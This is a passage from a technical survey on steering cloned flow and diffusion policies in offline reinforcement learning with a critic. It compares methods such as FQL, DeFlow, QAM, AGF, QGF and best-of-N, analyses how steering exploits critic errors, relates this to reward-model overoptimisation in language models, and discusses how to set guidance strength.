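Because the penalty is the squared distance from one of the clone's actions, FQL shifts the actions themselves, whereas a tilt changes their probabilities. With a critic of constant slope k, every action moves by k/(2α). In the post example, a critic that rises linearly from 4 to 10 has a slope of 3. At α = 1.5, FQL would move the right-hand action from +1 to +2 and the left-hand one from −1 to 0, where the post is. The tilted policy would keep both actions and choose the right-hand one more often.

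Mu and Zhang (2026), in *DeFlow*, keep the multi-step clone at run time and train a small network f to correct its output. The policy executes a + f(s, a), where a is the clone's action, so two samples from the same state can get different corrections. The loss for f is

−Q(s, a + f(s, a)) / average |Q| + α·‖ f(s, a) ‖²/d

where d is the number of action components. Training adjusts α automatically. It rises when the average of ‖f‖²/d exceeds a budget δ and falls otherwise, so δ sets the trade-off. Because δ measures distance, its meaning doesn't depend on the reward scale.

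The budget limits the mean squared correction across actions, not the correction to each one. With δ = 0.01, every component of every action could move by 0.1, or one action in a hundred could move by 1.0 in every component while the others stayed unchanged. Mu and Zhang do not claim a hard bound or a guarantee that the corrected action resembles the data. Their clone isn't strictly frozen during offline training, because it continues to train on the cloning loss, but it receives no gradient from the critic.

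On one Cube-Double task, the trained policy succeeded 62% of the time with the correction and 10% without it. Results against FQL are mixed. DeFlow scored higher on Cube-Double (40 to 29) and Puzzle-3x3 (43 to 30), but lower on the medium humanoid maze (48 to 58) and Puzzle-4x4 (11 to 17). Mu and Zhang say that a local correction cannot reliably find a distant behaviour that the clone misses.

### Cloning the better actions first

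Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Flow Policy*, combine AWR's idea with FQL's. They weight the clone's loss toward good actions, then keep FQL's one-step policy close to this better clone. The weight on a recorded action a is

1 / ( 1 + exp( −λ·[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]/η ) )

where a′ is now the one-step policy's own action in s, and λ is one over the average |Q|. If λ/η = 1 and the one-step policy's action is worth 8, a recorded action worth 10 gets a weight of 0.88 and one worth 4 gets 0.02. The weight never exceeds 1, so one grossly overrated action can't dominate training as it could in AWR.

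η controls how selective the clone is, and α controls how far the one-step policy may move from it. Performance is mainly sensitive to α. A very small η concentrates the clone on so few actions that training becomes unstable.

Removing the weights turns Guided Flow Policy into FQL, so comparing the two shows what the weights add. On the 100 OGBench tasks without images, Guided Flow Policy averages 52.8 and FQL 45.8. The two largest gains are on noisy datasets, Cube-Double (63, up from FQL's 38) and Cube-Triple (24, up from 4), but scores rise on most other datasets too. The weights seem to hurt on Puzzle-3x3, where Guided Flow Policy scores 23 and FQL 30.

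The weighted clone averages 33.1 when it acts alone. This supports Park and colleagues' preference for gradients over reweighting, and extends the evidence to flow policies. However, the comparison gives the one-step policy an advantage, because the critic learns the values of that policy's actions. On the standard Scene tasks, the weighted clone does slightly better, at 58 against 54.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also retuned the older methods, and some scores changed by more than the differences between the new methods. ReBRAC, for example, trains a simple policy to maximise Q while penalising squared distance from recorded actions. After they changed how it combined its two critics, its score on the medium humanoid maze rose from 22 to 59. Mu and Zhang's table uses the old score, so DeFlow's 48 appears to beat ReBRAC even though it is below the retuned result.

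### Choosing the clone's starting noise

Wagenmaker and colleagues proposed in 2025 to keep the clone's weights fixed and choose its starting noise z. A flow sampler is deterministic given z, so the action is a function of the state s and z. A small policy is trained by reinforcement learning to output the z that maximises Q(s, clone(s, z)). This small policy can treat z as its action and learn a critic for z directly, which avoids differentiating through the clone.

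In the post example, the clone mapped noise of 0.6 to +1 and noise of −0.6 to −1. A noise policy that always picks positive values would make the clone pass on the right every time without moving the action away from +1. FQL can't do this, because its distance penalty ties its action for each noise value to the clone's action for the same value.

Noise selection can reach only actions that the clone can generate, but this is a weak restriction for some clones. In the one-state example, an exact flow maps each noise value to itself, so z = 4 produces the action 4. The clone would produce an action that large only about once in 30,000 draws. The noise policy therefore needs a limit on the size of z, and this limit sets the trade-off. Restricting z to between −2 and 2 would have the same effect here as the earlier support constraint on actions.

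### Adjoint matching, and a network that learns the guidance

QAM, or Q-learning with adjoint matching, which Li and Levine published in 2026, trains the whole flow policy but aims at the exact tilted policy. It starts from the critic's gradient at a finished action and carries it back through the clone's sampling steps. The result at time t is the adjoint, λ_t, which measures how a small change in the noisy action a_t would change the final value. QAM then trains a copy of the clone, by squared error, so that its velocity differs from the clone's by

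( (1 − t)/t )·λ_t/β

The adjoint enters the loss as a fixed target, so no gradient flows back through the trained policy's own sampling chain.

The training samples have to come from a sampler that adds enough fresh noise to make the finished action independent of the starting noise. Otherwise, the policy could only improve the outcome of each starting noise separately, and its actions would not follow the tilted distribution. In the one-state example, the correction is (1 − t)/(β·c), which is the exact guidance from the earlier table. The drawback of training the policy this way is that β is fixed in the weights.

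Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF), from Kim and colleagues in September 2026, puts the adjoint into a separate network and leaves the policy alone. For a given state and starting noise, it looks for corrections u_t to the velocity that maximise

Q(s, final action) − ( 1/(2w) )·∫ ‖ u_t ‖² dt

The solution is u_t = w·λ_t, with λ_t now taken along the guided path. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the frozen policy with the current guidance network g, and keep the noisy actions along the way.
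2. Take the critic's gradient at the finished action. This is the last λ.
3. Carry it back one step at a time: λ_t = λ_{t+δ} + δ·Jᵀ·λ_{t+δ}, where J is the Jacobian of the policy's velocity.
4. Train g(s, a_t, t) on the squared error ‖ g − λ_t ‖².

Training has to regenerate the paths as g improves, because better guidance leads to different noisy actions. It uses w = 1, but the user can choose any w when running the policy. At w = 4, the sampler follows paths that differ from those in training, so g may be less accurate. AGF keeps the starting noise fixed and adds no fresh noise, so its target is not the tilted policy. In the one-state example, it would shift the average action by 1.57w, as full backpropagation did.

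AGF avoids the critic's backward passes. It also saves memory on the robot, because its guidance network has about a seventh as many parameters as the gradient-guided sampler QGF needs. But each task needs its own guidance network as well as its own critics. Training the guidance network takes about 40 minutes per thousand updates on one graphics card, and Kim and colleagues used a thousand updates for their largest model. AGF saved 20 milliseconds per action chunk on the robot, so it would take 120,000 chunks to recover 40 minutes of computing. The savings matter more when memory is short or a control loop can't tolerate the delay.

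### Trained and guided policies compared

Zhou and colleagues compared QGF with five methods that train the policy toward high value, including FQL and QAM. All six methods used the same IQL critic and were tested on 20 OGBench tasks with ten seeds. QGF beat most of the five and was slightly ahead of the best, EDP. Like QGF, EDP evaluates the critic at a one-step estimate of the finished action, but it uses the critic's gradient to update the policy's weights. Using this estimate may therefore matter more than whether the gradient is applied during training or sampling. QGF also outperformed FQL on average in Zhou and Levine's later comparison, described in the previous section.

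Using the same critic for every method isolates policy extraction, but it also removes an advantage of trained methods such as FQL and Diffusion-QL, which normally train the critic on their own policy's actions. QGF still beat QAM when both used a critic trained this way, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat that test with the other trained methods. Their comparison does not include DeFlow or Guided Flow Policy.

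Zhou and colleagues also ran QAM in the model-size experiment described earlier. The increase in size that raised QGF's success almost fourfold did not help QAM, which could no longer complete the tasks at the largest size. They attribute the difference to the instability of training a policy against a changing critic. The experiment covered only one environment and one trained method, so it is limited evidence about scaling in general.

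Kim and colleagues tested QAM on much larger models. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with one guidance strength for each group of tasks.

| Tasks and model | Clone | QAM | QGF | AGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, SmolVLA | 67.9 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| LIBERO-Pro, MolmoAct2 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

QAM has the highest average with SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, so training the policy can work well at a size far beyond Zhou and colleagues' networks. But it made the policy much worse with MolmoAct2, which has 5.5 billion. QAM and AGF had the same training time on that model, but QAM had to backpropagate through all of it, whereas AGF needed only the part that produces actions. A longer or more careful run might have avoided the problem. Still, training a policy of this size can fail when given enough time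 to train a guidance network.

The two approaches can also be combined. Park and colleagues took policies trained with an IQL critic and, when running them, moved each action a small step up the critic's gradient. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks they tried.

### When training is worth its cost

Training has the clearest advantage when the policy must act quickly. By the rough count used earlier for QGF, one guided action takes 50 network evaluations and gradients, while FQL needs one evaluation. With small networks, the difference in time per action is much smaller. Mu and Zhang measured 4.2 milliseconds per action for FQL and 4.5 for DeFlow, which runs all the clone's steps and then the correction. Most of that time must be overhead that both methods share. A one-step policy should save more time with a large model.

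Such a policy can also be trained without distilling a slower one. In *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026) train one network to make jumps of any length along the path from noise to action. The network learns the shortest jumps by ordinary flow matching. It learns longer ones by matching each to two shorter jumps in a row, until one jump covers the whole path. The critic's gradient passes through that single jump. They report better scores than Diffusion-QL on D4RL, with faster training and sampling.

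Speed also matters during training if the critic is to improve along with the policy. A critic that learns from the policy's own actions needs a new a′ for every transition in every batch, and a one-step policy produces these with much less computation than guided sampling would. Repeated improvement of this kind is most useful when the policy can later collect new data. After further online training on one Puzzle-4x4 task, DeFlow rose from 4% to 100% and FQL from 8% to 38%, though FQL's runs varied enormously. But a policy trained toward high value isn't always the better starting point. On a medium humanoid maze, DeFlow rose from 13% to 65%, while IFQL, a flow version of IDQL that selects among samples from a behaviour-cloned policy, rose from 56% to 82%.

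The policy has to be trained again whenever the trade-off needs to change. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues did about 15,000 training runs for their study, including those for the older methods. One run of their own method takes under 30 minutes on a modern graphics card, so a search over α is practical for networks of that size. For a robot model with billions of parameters, each new value of α or β could mean another long and possibly unstable run. DeFlow adjusts its penalty automatically, but someone still has to choose δ, so the problem remains. Choosing w for a guided policy also takes trials on the robot or in a simulator, but no training between them.

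## How steering comes to exploit the critic's errors

A cloned policy can be steered by selecting among its samples, guiding its sampler or training a policy toward high value. All three methods favour actions with high critic scores. A score is the action's true value plus an error, so the methods favour actions the critic overestimates as well as good ones. Whether this lowers the true return depends on where the errors lie and how the effects of the policy's choices add up over an episode.

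### High scores come partly from positive errors

Let q be the true value of an action drawn by the clone, and e the critic's error on it. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Best-of-N keeps the action with the highest q + e. If k is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws (1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16), then on average

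predicted gain = k·√(σ_q² + σ_e²)

true gain = k·σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The difference between the predicted and true gains is due to the critic's error. With σ_q = σ_e = 1, best-of-16 has a predicted gain of 2.5 and a true gain of 1.25. If the clone's actions are all about equally good, with σ_q = 0.1 and σ_e still 1, the predicted gain is 1.77 but the true gain is only 0.018.

In both cases the policy is disappointing but no worse than the clone, because independent errors can't make the true gain negative. If q and e are correlated, the numerator of the true gain becomes σ_q² plus their covariance, and selection makes the policy worse than the clone when that sum is negative. This can only happen if the critic overrates poor actions more than good ones.

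An offline critic can easily have this flaw, because its errors tend to be larger on rare actions, and rare actions are often poor. Suppose a critic averages the recorded returns of each action, and single returns have a standard deviation of 1. Ten actions have 10,000 returns each, and ten others have four each. The critic's errors then have a standard deviation of 0.01 on the common actions and 0.5 on the rare ones. If all twenty actions have the same true value, the highest estimate is for a rare action 99.9% of the time and is too high by about 0.77 on average. The behaviour policy takes the rare actions only 0.04% of the time. If each rare action is really worth 0.5 less than the common ones, a policy that maximises the estimate still picks a rare one 81% of the time.

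A neural network's error on a rare action depends on how the network extrapolates from common ones, because it doesn't average each action separately. This extrapolation may work well or, as with the straight-line critic in the one-state example, very badly.

### Unfamiliar states and inexact samplers

A steered policy can also fail because the sampler doesn't produce the intended distribution. In Zhou and colleagues' one-dimensional test, guidance using the critic's gradient at the noisy action missed the best action even though the critic was exact. With an exact critic, predicted and true value are equal, so a sampler that misses good actions lowers both. If stronger guidance lowers the critic's scores, the sampler is therefore the first thing to check. If the scores rise while success falls, the critic's errors or unfamiliar states are more likely causes. These causes can combine, because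 a sampler that overshoots moves the policy further into the region where the critic is wrong.

The remaining source of harm is drift into states the data do not cover. To study such states, Park and colleagues trained policies offline with IQL on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. They measured the squared difference between each policy's actions and an expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy visited when it ran. In many of the tasks, online training reduced only the error on visited states, while the other two errors often did not change at all. The error on visited states also predicted performance best.

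Their measure is a proxy, because it counts a different but equally good action as an error, and the policies were not steered clones. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can look as good as it will ever get on recorded states and yet perform badly when it runs. In unfamiliar states, the clone and the critic both extrapolate. The critic may still be useful there, since small steps up its gradient at run time improved many of Park and colleagues' policies.

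To tell drift from bad single actions, one could reset a simulator to recorded states, take one steered action in each, and let the clone finish the episode. If single steered actions help but steering throughout the episode hurts, the steered policy must be doing badly in the states that only steering reaches. None of the three cases below includes this test.

### Small changes add up over an episode

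The clone and the steered policy act in the same environment. If one divides the probability of an episode under the steered policy by its probability under the clone, the terms for the first state and for every transition cancel. Only the action probabilities remain. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the steered policy's episodes gives

KL between episodes = sum over steps of the average KL(π ‖ μ) in the states that π visits

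If the steered policy diverges from the clone by 0.1 nats per step, the divergence over a 200-step episode is 20 nats. A typical steered episode is then roughly e²⁰, or 500 million, times more likely under the steered policy than under the clone.

Inspecting single actions would reveal very little of this. For a normal distribution, 0.1 nats is a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, which puts about 7% of the steered actions outside the range that contains 95% of the clone's. But if each action is a small movement along a line and nothing corrects the shift, the steered policy's average position after 200 steps is 6.3 standard deviations from the clone's. The clone would get that far only about once in several billion episodes. A policy that reacts to its position and corrects itself would drift much less.

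A large divergence isn't harmful in itself, because a policy has to move away from a poor clone to do better. Success or failure is determined by the episode, so the KL divergence between two success rates can't exceed the divergence between the episodes. This gives a minimum for any observed change from a success rate of q to one of p:

KL between episodes ≥ p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

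On Cube-Double, Lin and colleagues' best-of-4 policy succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the clone. A gap that large requires a KL divergence from the clone of at least 1.5 nats per episode. A single best-of-4 choice contributes at most 0.64 nats, so the improvement must have come from at least three decisions. Harm from the critic's errors can also accumulate over several decisions.

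### The noisy-action gradient reached the highest scores

Zhou and colleagues compared the critic's average scores for actions produced by each type of guidance across 20 OGBench tasks. They used best-of-N as the reference for what a good optimiser of the critic should achieve, and QGF came close to it. For most of the gradients, higher scores roughly corresponded to better performance. The exception was the gradient taken at the noisy action, which scored higher than best-of-N but had a success rate about nine points below QGF's.

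Zhou and colleagues then measured how far each method's actions were from the action best-of-N chose and from the nearest action in the dataset. They used 256 observations and four seeds on the same 20 tasks. The noisy-action gradient produced the actions farthest from both. They conclude that this method exploits the critic by generating out-of-distribution actions.

That is probably right, although the method whose performance they call poor still beat full backpropagation through the sampler. Sampler error alone should lower the scores, so it can't easily explain why they were higher than those of best-of-N. But the evidence consists of average scores, distances and success. Zhou and colleagues did not execute the high-scoring actions from the same states to measure their true value. The distant actions may have been bad in themselves or may have led the policy into states from which it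 could not recover.

### Best-of-N collapsed on a large robot model

Kim and colleagues saw the worst failure when they tested MolmoAct2 on the four LIBERO-Pro suites. They ran each of a suite's ten tasks ten times in its original form and ten times under each of four alterations, for 500 episodes per suite. For every task, they trained ten critics on the policy's own episodes, using the SARSA target. They scored each action chunk by the mean of the ten critics' estimates minus half the standard deviation, to penalise chunks on which the critics disagree.

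The table gives success rates in per cent, with the predicted advantage of the chosen chunk in brackets. This advantage is the chunk's score minus the average score of all candidates.

| Suite | Clone | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 | Best-of-16 | QGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 (0.224) | 2.0 (0.344) | 0.6 (0.446) | 76.0 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 (0.218) | 0.0 (0.309) | 0.0 (0.359) | 84.6 |
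| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 (0.253) | 1.2 (0.363) | 0.2 (0.438) | 76.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 (0.105) | 0.0 (0.137) | 0.0 (0.166) | 67.8 |

As N rises, the predicted advantage rises and the policy stops succeeding. The rise in predicted advantage is little evidence by itself that steering is exploiting the critic's errors, because with any critic, even a perfect one, the best of sixteen scores exceeds the average by more than the best of four does.

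The size of the predicted advantage is stronger evidence of error. By the performance difference lemma, the improvement in return equals the average discounted sum of the clone's true advantages over the steered policy's episodes. If success is worth 1, an episode has 20 decisions and the discount is 0.99 per decision, a true advantage of 0.224 at every decision would raise the return by about 4. But the return cannot exceed 1, so most of the predicted advantage must be error.

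Kim and colleagues confirmed that best-of-N used the same critic as QGF, ranked high scores first, and drew its candidates independently. They argue that best-of-N collapses because choosing among more samples increasingly favours rare candidates whose value the critic overestimates, while QGF and AGF make only local corrections where the critic has enough data. They did not measure how rare the chosen candidates were or how wrong the critic was about them.

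Their explanation is incomplete. On the unaltered tasks, the clone succeeded 97.2% of the time and best-of-4 only 8.2%. Suppose the clone fails only when it draws a single fatal action. Best-of-4 draws four times as many actions, so the chance that none of them is fatal is 0.972⁴, or 89%. Even if the critic always ranked fatal actions highest, best-of-4 would still succeed 89% of the time, as long as it stayed in the kinds of state that the clone visits.

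The collapse must therefore involve choices that would not cause failure individually. The success rates also imply this, since a fall from 97.2% to 8.2% requires at least 3.0 nats per episode, and hence at least five best-of-4 decisions. A critic that scores slow movements slightly higher could cause the collapse if its scores led to a slower movement at every decision until time ran out, even though no single movement was unusual.

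The predicted advantages also give little sign that a few extreme scores dominate. If they did, going from four candidates to sixteen would raise the predicted advantage almost fourfold, because an extreme candidate would be almost four times as likely to be drawn. If the scores were normally distributed, the predicted advantage would rise by a factor of 1.7. The observed factors are between 1.6 and 2.0. This check is rough, because policies using different numbers of candidates also visited different states.

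The success of the same critic under QGF is weaker evidence than it appears. QGF raised the average by only about one point, and the lowest guidance strength tested worked best on two suites. QGF may have avoided the collapse mainly because it barely changed the policy. Kim and colleagues tried no N below four, so they did not test best-of-N at an equally mild setting.

### Training moved policies outside the clone's usual range

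Training can cause drift, just as selection can. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues trained three diffusion policies from the same starting weights on AntSoccer-Arena, where a simulated four-legged robot moves a ball. To define the clone's 95% region, they generated 1,000 actions from the clone, projected them onto two dimensions, and used half to estimate a density and the other half to set the boundary. The share of actions outside this region was 6.8% for the clone itself, 16.8% for value maximisation and 31.3% for weighted regression.

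Actions outside the boundary tended to have higher estimated advantages or ranks, so the policies had moved toward actions the critic rated more highly. Lin and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the policy moves toward overrated actions and the critic becomes less reliable on them.

Weighted regression drifted most, even though, as Park and colleagues point out, it can only produce recorded actions or blends of them. These include rare actions and points in the gaps between clusters, many of which can lie outside the clone's 95% region.

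A policy with a larger share of actions outside the clone's usual range is also not necessarily worse. In the one-state example, 95% of the clone's actions fall between −1.96 and 1.96. An exact tilt with 1/β = 0.99 puts 16.8% of its actions outside that range and has a true value of 0.50. A stronger tilt, with 1/β = 1.47, puts 31.3% outside and has a higher true value, 0.68. The best action, a = 2, lies just outside the range, so a policy has to leave the range to reach it.

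Lin and colleagues say that the boundary is not a formal test of whether an action is out of distribution. The comparison also covers only one environment. Repeating it with a critic trained first and then frozen would show how much of the drift came from the loop and how much from ordinary reweighting.

### Why best-of-N works in some studies and not in others

The best-of-N results described earlier were much better. With Lin and colleagues' IQL critic on Cube-Double, success declined beyond four candidates but stayed far above the clone's. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, best-of-16 slightly outperformed QGF. Even Kim and colleagues saw no collapse with their other two models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Best-of-N changed SmolVLA's success by −0.4 to +1.4 points on the four LIBERO suites and raised π0.5's by 1.6 points on RoboCasa.

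Data coverage could explain part of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues trained their critics on 100 million transitions of mixed quality. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on episodes from a single policy that almost never failed on some tasks. A critic trained mainly on successful episodes has few examples of bad actions to learn from. But SmolVLA's and π0.5's critics also learned from their own policies' episodes, so the type of data can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data or the variety of actions may also have differed between the models.

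How often the clone already succeeds might also matter. When a clone nearly always succeeds, its actions have similar true values, so differences in the critic's scores are mostly error. The clone on Cube-Double usually fails, so even a critic that is right only moderately often can improve results a lot. However, this explanation doesn't fit all of Kim and colleagues' results. SmolVLA succeeded 89.6% of the time on the Object suite and didn't collapse under best-of-N. MolmoAct2 succeeded only 23.0% of the time when objects were in altered positions, and best-of-4 still reduced that to 1.2%.

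Kim and colleagues showed that their critics gave higher values to successful LIBERO episodes than to failed ones, and that the values rose as a successful episode progressed. A critic could pass both tests using only the state and ignoring the action, for example by assigning a high value whenever a ball is already in the gripper, whatever the arm does next. Best-of-N compares actions within one state, so such a critic could still rank the candidates badly.

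A few simple controls would help narrow down the possible explanations. Choosing one of the four candidates at random would test the rest of the procedure, and should give about the clone's success rate, as it did for Lin and colleagues. Kim and colleagues report no such run for MolmoAct2. Comparing the spread of critic scores across their three models would show whether MolmoAct2's scores were unusually spread out, and retraining its critics on more episodes would directly test the coverage explanation.

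Lin and colleagues attribute their milder decline to the critic overrating unfamiliar actions that appear when there are more candidates, but this explanation is also untested. Success would also fall if the critic ranked some ordinary actions wrongly, because the choice of action follows the critic's ranking more closely as the number of candidates, N, grows. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how unusual the chosen actions are at each N.

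### The same curve in language models

Researchers who train language models on human preferences encountered this problem earlier and measured it more systematically. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They treated the large model's scores as the true reward, which they could see rise and then fall as optimisation continued.

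They plotted the gain in true reward against d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N, the curves fitted

gain = d·(α − β·d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the temperature). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better, with β·log d in place of β·d.

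The one-state example follows the first formula exactly. Tilting the clone to a mean of m costs m²/2 nats, so m = √2·d. The true value rises by m − m²/4, and therefore

gain = √2·d − d²/2 = d·(√2 − d/2)

Here α = √2 and β = 1/2. The true gain peaks at 1 when d = √2, or 2 nats, and falls back to zero at 8 nats. The predicted gain is √2·d, a straight line that touches the true curve only at d = 0. Best-of-N follows almost the same formula in this example. Its true gain is within about 0.03 of d·(1.5 − 0.48·d) for N from 2 to 1,000.

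The square root has a simple explanation. A gentle exponential tilt raises the true value in proportion to 1/β, with β now the temperature again, while the KL divergence grows with the square of 1/β. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL at first. Working out the constant gives

α = √2 × (correlation between critic and true value) × (standard deviation of true value)

with both quantities measured over the clone's own actions. The initial slope thus depends on how well the critic ranks ordinary actions. It contains no information about where the peak is, because the peak depends on how the ranking deteriorates further out. The exact match in the one-state example comes from using a quadratic true value and a normal clone, so it is no evidence that robot policies follow the same formula.

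Later work found that over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) saw similar declines with DPO and related methods, often before a single pass through the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it because their members made some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes may also explain why the penalty for disagreement among ten critics did not prevent best-of-N from failing on MolmoAct2, since the penalty is small when all ten overrate an action by similar amounts.

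However, a small d doesn't guarantee safety. With the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, nearly all of the predicted gain can be error even when the KL is very small.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

A critic bootstraps, so its errors at one state spread to earlier states, whereas a reward model learns from fixed labels that its errors can't alter. The critic also predicts the return of a particular policy, and steering changes that policy. Strong steering can therefore lead to poor actions even when the critic is exact, as in the two-step task where the tilted policy missed a reward of 10.

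In the usual language-model experiment, best-of-N chooses once among complete responses, whereas a robot chooses at every decision, and each choice affects which states come next. Over 20 decisions, best-of-4 can add up to 12.7 nats of divergence from the cloned policy. A single choice would need about 900,000 candidates to diverge that much. A value of N that seems conservative for a language model may therefore not be conservative for a robot.

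Language models assign a probability to each token in a finite list. A sampled response is always something the original model could have written, and its KL contribution is easy to calculate. With continuous actions, a gradient can push a robot's movement to a value that the clone would almost never produce. The divergence is also hard to measure because the likelihood of a flow policy cannot be evaluated exactly, as Zhou and colleagues point out. This makes it difficult to draw the language-model curve for a guided robot policy, and none of the three robot studies above plots success against √KL.

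## Setting the guidance strength

Every way of steering a clone has a strength setting: w for a guided sampler, 1/β for an exponential tilt and N for best-of-N. If sampling is accurate, trying several values and keeping the one whose actions the critic scores highest always selects the strongest setting tried. For the exponential tilt, the predicted value rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the critic's Q under the tilted policy, which is never negative. For best-of-N, an extra draw can't lower the highest score. In the one-state example, a search over tilts from m = 0 to m = 4 would choose m = 4, where the true value is no better than the clone's.

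The choice therefore needs information that the steering critic can't supply. Published studies mostly get it by running the policy.

### What the published sweeps found

Frans and colleagues trained one CFGRL network per task and seed, then tried each with w = 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. They report that performance rose with w up to a "divergence point". In their goal-reaching experiments without a critic, they attribute the occasional decline at high w to the policy moving too far from the data.

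Sweeping w this way reduces the number of training runs but not the number of evaluations. On the nine OGBench tasks with four seeds, CFGRL needs 36 trained networks and 180 evaluations if every setting uses every seed. FQL, with five values of its penalty, needs 180 trained networks and 180 evaluations. Frans and colleagues say that tuning a training penalty in realistic settings requires a reliable offline evaluation method or a validation task. Choosing w requires the same. CFGRL trains offline, but its reported scores depend on a w chosen by running the policy in the simulator.

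Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with QGF. In most environments, performance rose sharply with guidance strength, but too high a strength could lower it. They tried nine strengths from 0.004 to 0.12. At ten episodes per evaluation, testing all nine on two tasks takes 180 episodes per environment for each seed. The table gives the strengths they chose, including for QGF combined with best-of-N and for their own runs of CFGRL.

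| Environment | QGF | QGF with best-of-N | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-Triple | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Cube-Quadruple | 0.10 | 0.008 | 3 |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Scene | 0.12 | 0.02 | 5 |

QGF's best strength varies sixfold between environments. On Scene it is the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better. CFGRL's best w on Scene is above the range that Frans and colleagues searched. With that w, CFGRL succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for QGF.

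Adding best-of-N reduced the best guidance strength by a factor of 3 to 12.5. Guidance and best-of-N both favour actions to which the same critic assigns high values, so a practitioner who combines them should tune them together.

The right guidance strength also depends on the critic. In the goal-reaching experiments, QGF used a strength of 3 on Cube-Triple, fifty times the value in the table. The critic in those experiments was trained on longer chunks and for many goals, and its gradients could easily have had a different scale.

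In the best-of-N sweep by Lin and colleagues on Cube-Double, performance changed little near the best N. With their IQL critic, halving or doubling the best N lowered the score by about eight points, compared with a gain of 70 points over the clone. But the best N for one task was not reliably the best for another, even in the same environment. On the five HumanoidMaze tasks, it was 16, 8, 2, 1 and 2.

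### Signals that need no trials

Without a sweep, a practitioner has to judge each strength from the recorded data. Several measurements can help, but each can miss the errors that matter.

One is a held-out critic, trained on separate episodes and never used for steering. If its errors are independent of the steering critic's, it estimates the true gain without bias, because steering has not selected for its errors. Shared errors bias the estimate. In the earlier example of a clone whose actions are nearly all equally good, best-of-16 had a true gain of 0.018. A held-out critic whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the steering critic's would predict a gain of 0.90, about fifty times the true gain. Holding out episodes also leaves less data for training the steering critic.

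Disagreement within an ensemble has the same weakness. Suppose several of the straight-line critics in the one-state example each learned from their own 10,000 actions, with no noise in the recorded returns. Their estimates at a = 4 would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but every estimate would be too high by about 3.75. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to reduce the guidance strength, but low disagreement doesn't justify raising it.

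Distance to the nearest recorded action doesn't depend on the critic. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it was largest for the guidance method that exploited the critic, but it becomes less sensitive to steering as actions get longer. Suppose an action chunk has 25 numbers, each with a standard normal distribution under the clone. Two independent chunks are typically 7.1 apart. Steering that shifts every number by half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 3.1 nats from the clone, but raises the typical distance to a recorded chunk only to 7.5. The nearest recorded action may also come from a state where it made sense, even if it doesn't make sense in the current one.

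For a guided deterministic sampler, a more sensitive measure is the distance between the actions it produces from the same noise with and without guidance. In the example above, a uniform shift would give a distance of 2.5, compared with zero for the clone. Dividing this distance by the spread of the clone's actions gives a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the reward scale. For best-of-N, the formula log N − (N − 1)/N already gives the divergence.

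The share of actions outside the clone's usual region is easy to interpret, but there is no obvious limit to set on it. In the one-state example, the best exact tilt puts 52% of its actions outside the range that contains 95% of the clone's, so a limit of 20% would keep the guidance much too weak.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. It is the most direct substitute for trials because the return is what the practitioner wants to know.

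Importance sampling weights the return of each recorded episode in proportion to the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. These probabilities are hard to compute for a guided flow policy. Best-of-N is easier if the clone matches the behaviour policy, because the ratio for one action is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the clone's actions that the critic scores lower than that action. Sampling from the clone gives an estimate of u.

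However, the ratios multiply along an episode, so a few episodes soon dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. For best-of-N, the average squared weight after H decisions is

( N²/(2N − 1) )^H

At N = 4, the effective sample size of 10,000 recorded episodes is about 70 after six decisions and less than one after twenty. Importance sampling could therefore help when the guidance is very mild or the task is very short, but not when the task has hundreds of decisions.

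Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of ratios by training a new critic for each candidate policy, bootstrapping on that policy's own actions. But the new critic is trained on the same dataset and must extrapolate to the same unfamiliar actions. In the one-state example, a straight-line critic trained this way would be identical to the first critic.

Practitioners often judge an evaluation method by its rank correlation, which measures how well it orders policies. In the one-state table with m = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation between predicted and true value is 1 over the first three rows and 0 over all five. An evaluator can therefore order policies well near the data and fail on a wider sweep. A good record at comparing different algorithms would also be weak evidence that an evaluator is reliable for choosing a guidance strength, because the policies in a strength sweep differ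 mainly in their distance from the data, and the evaluator's error tends to grow with that distance.

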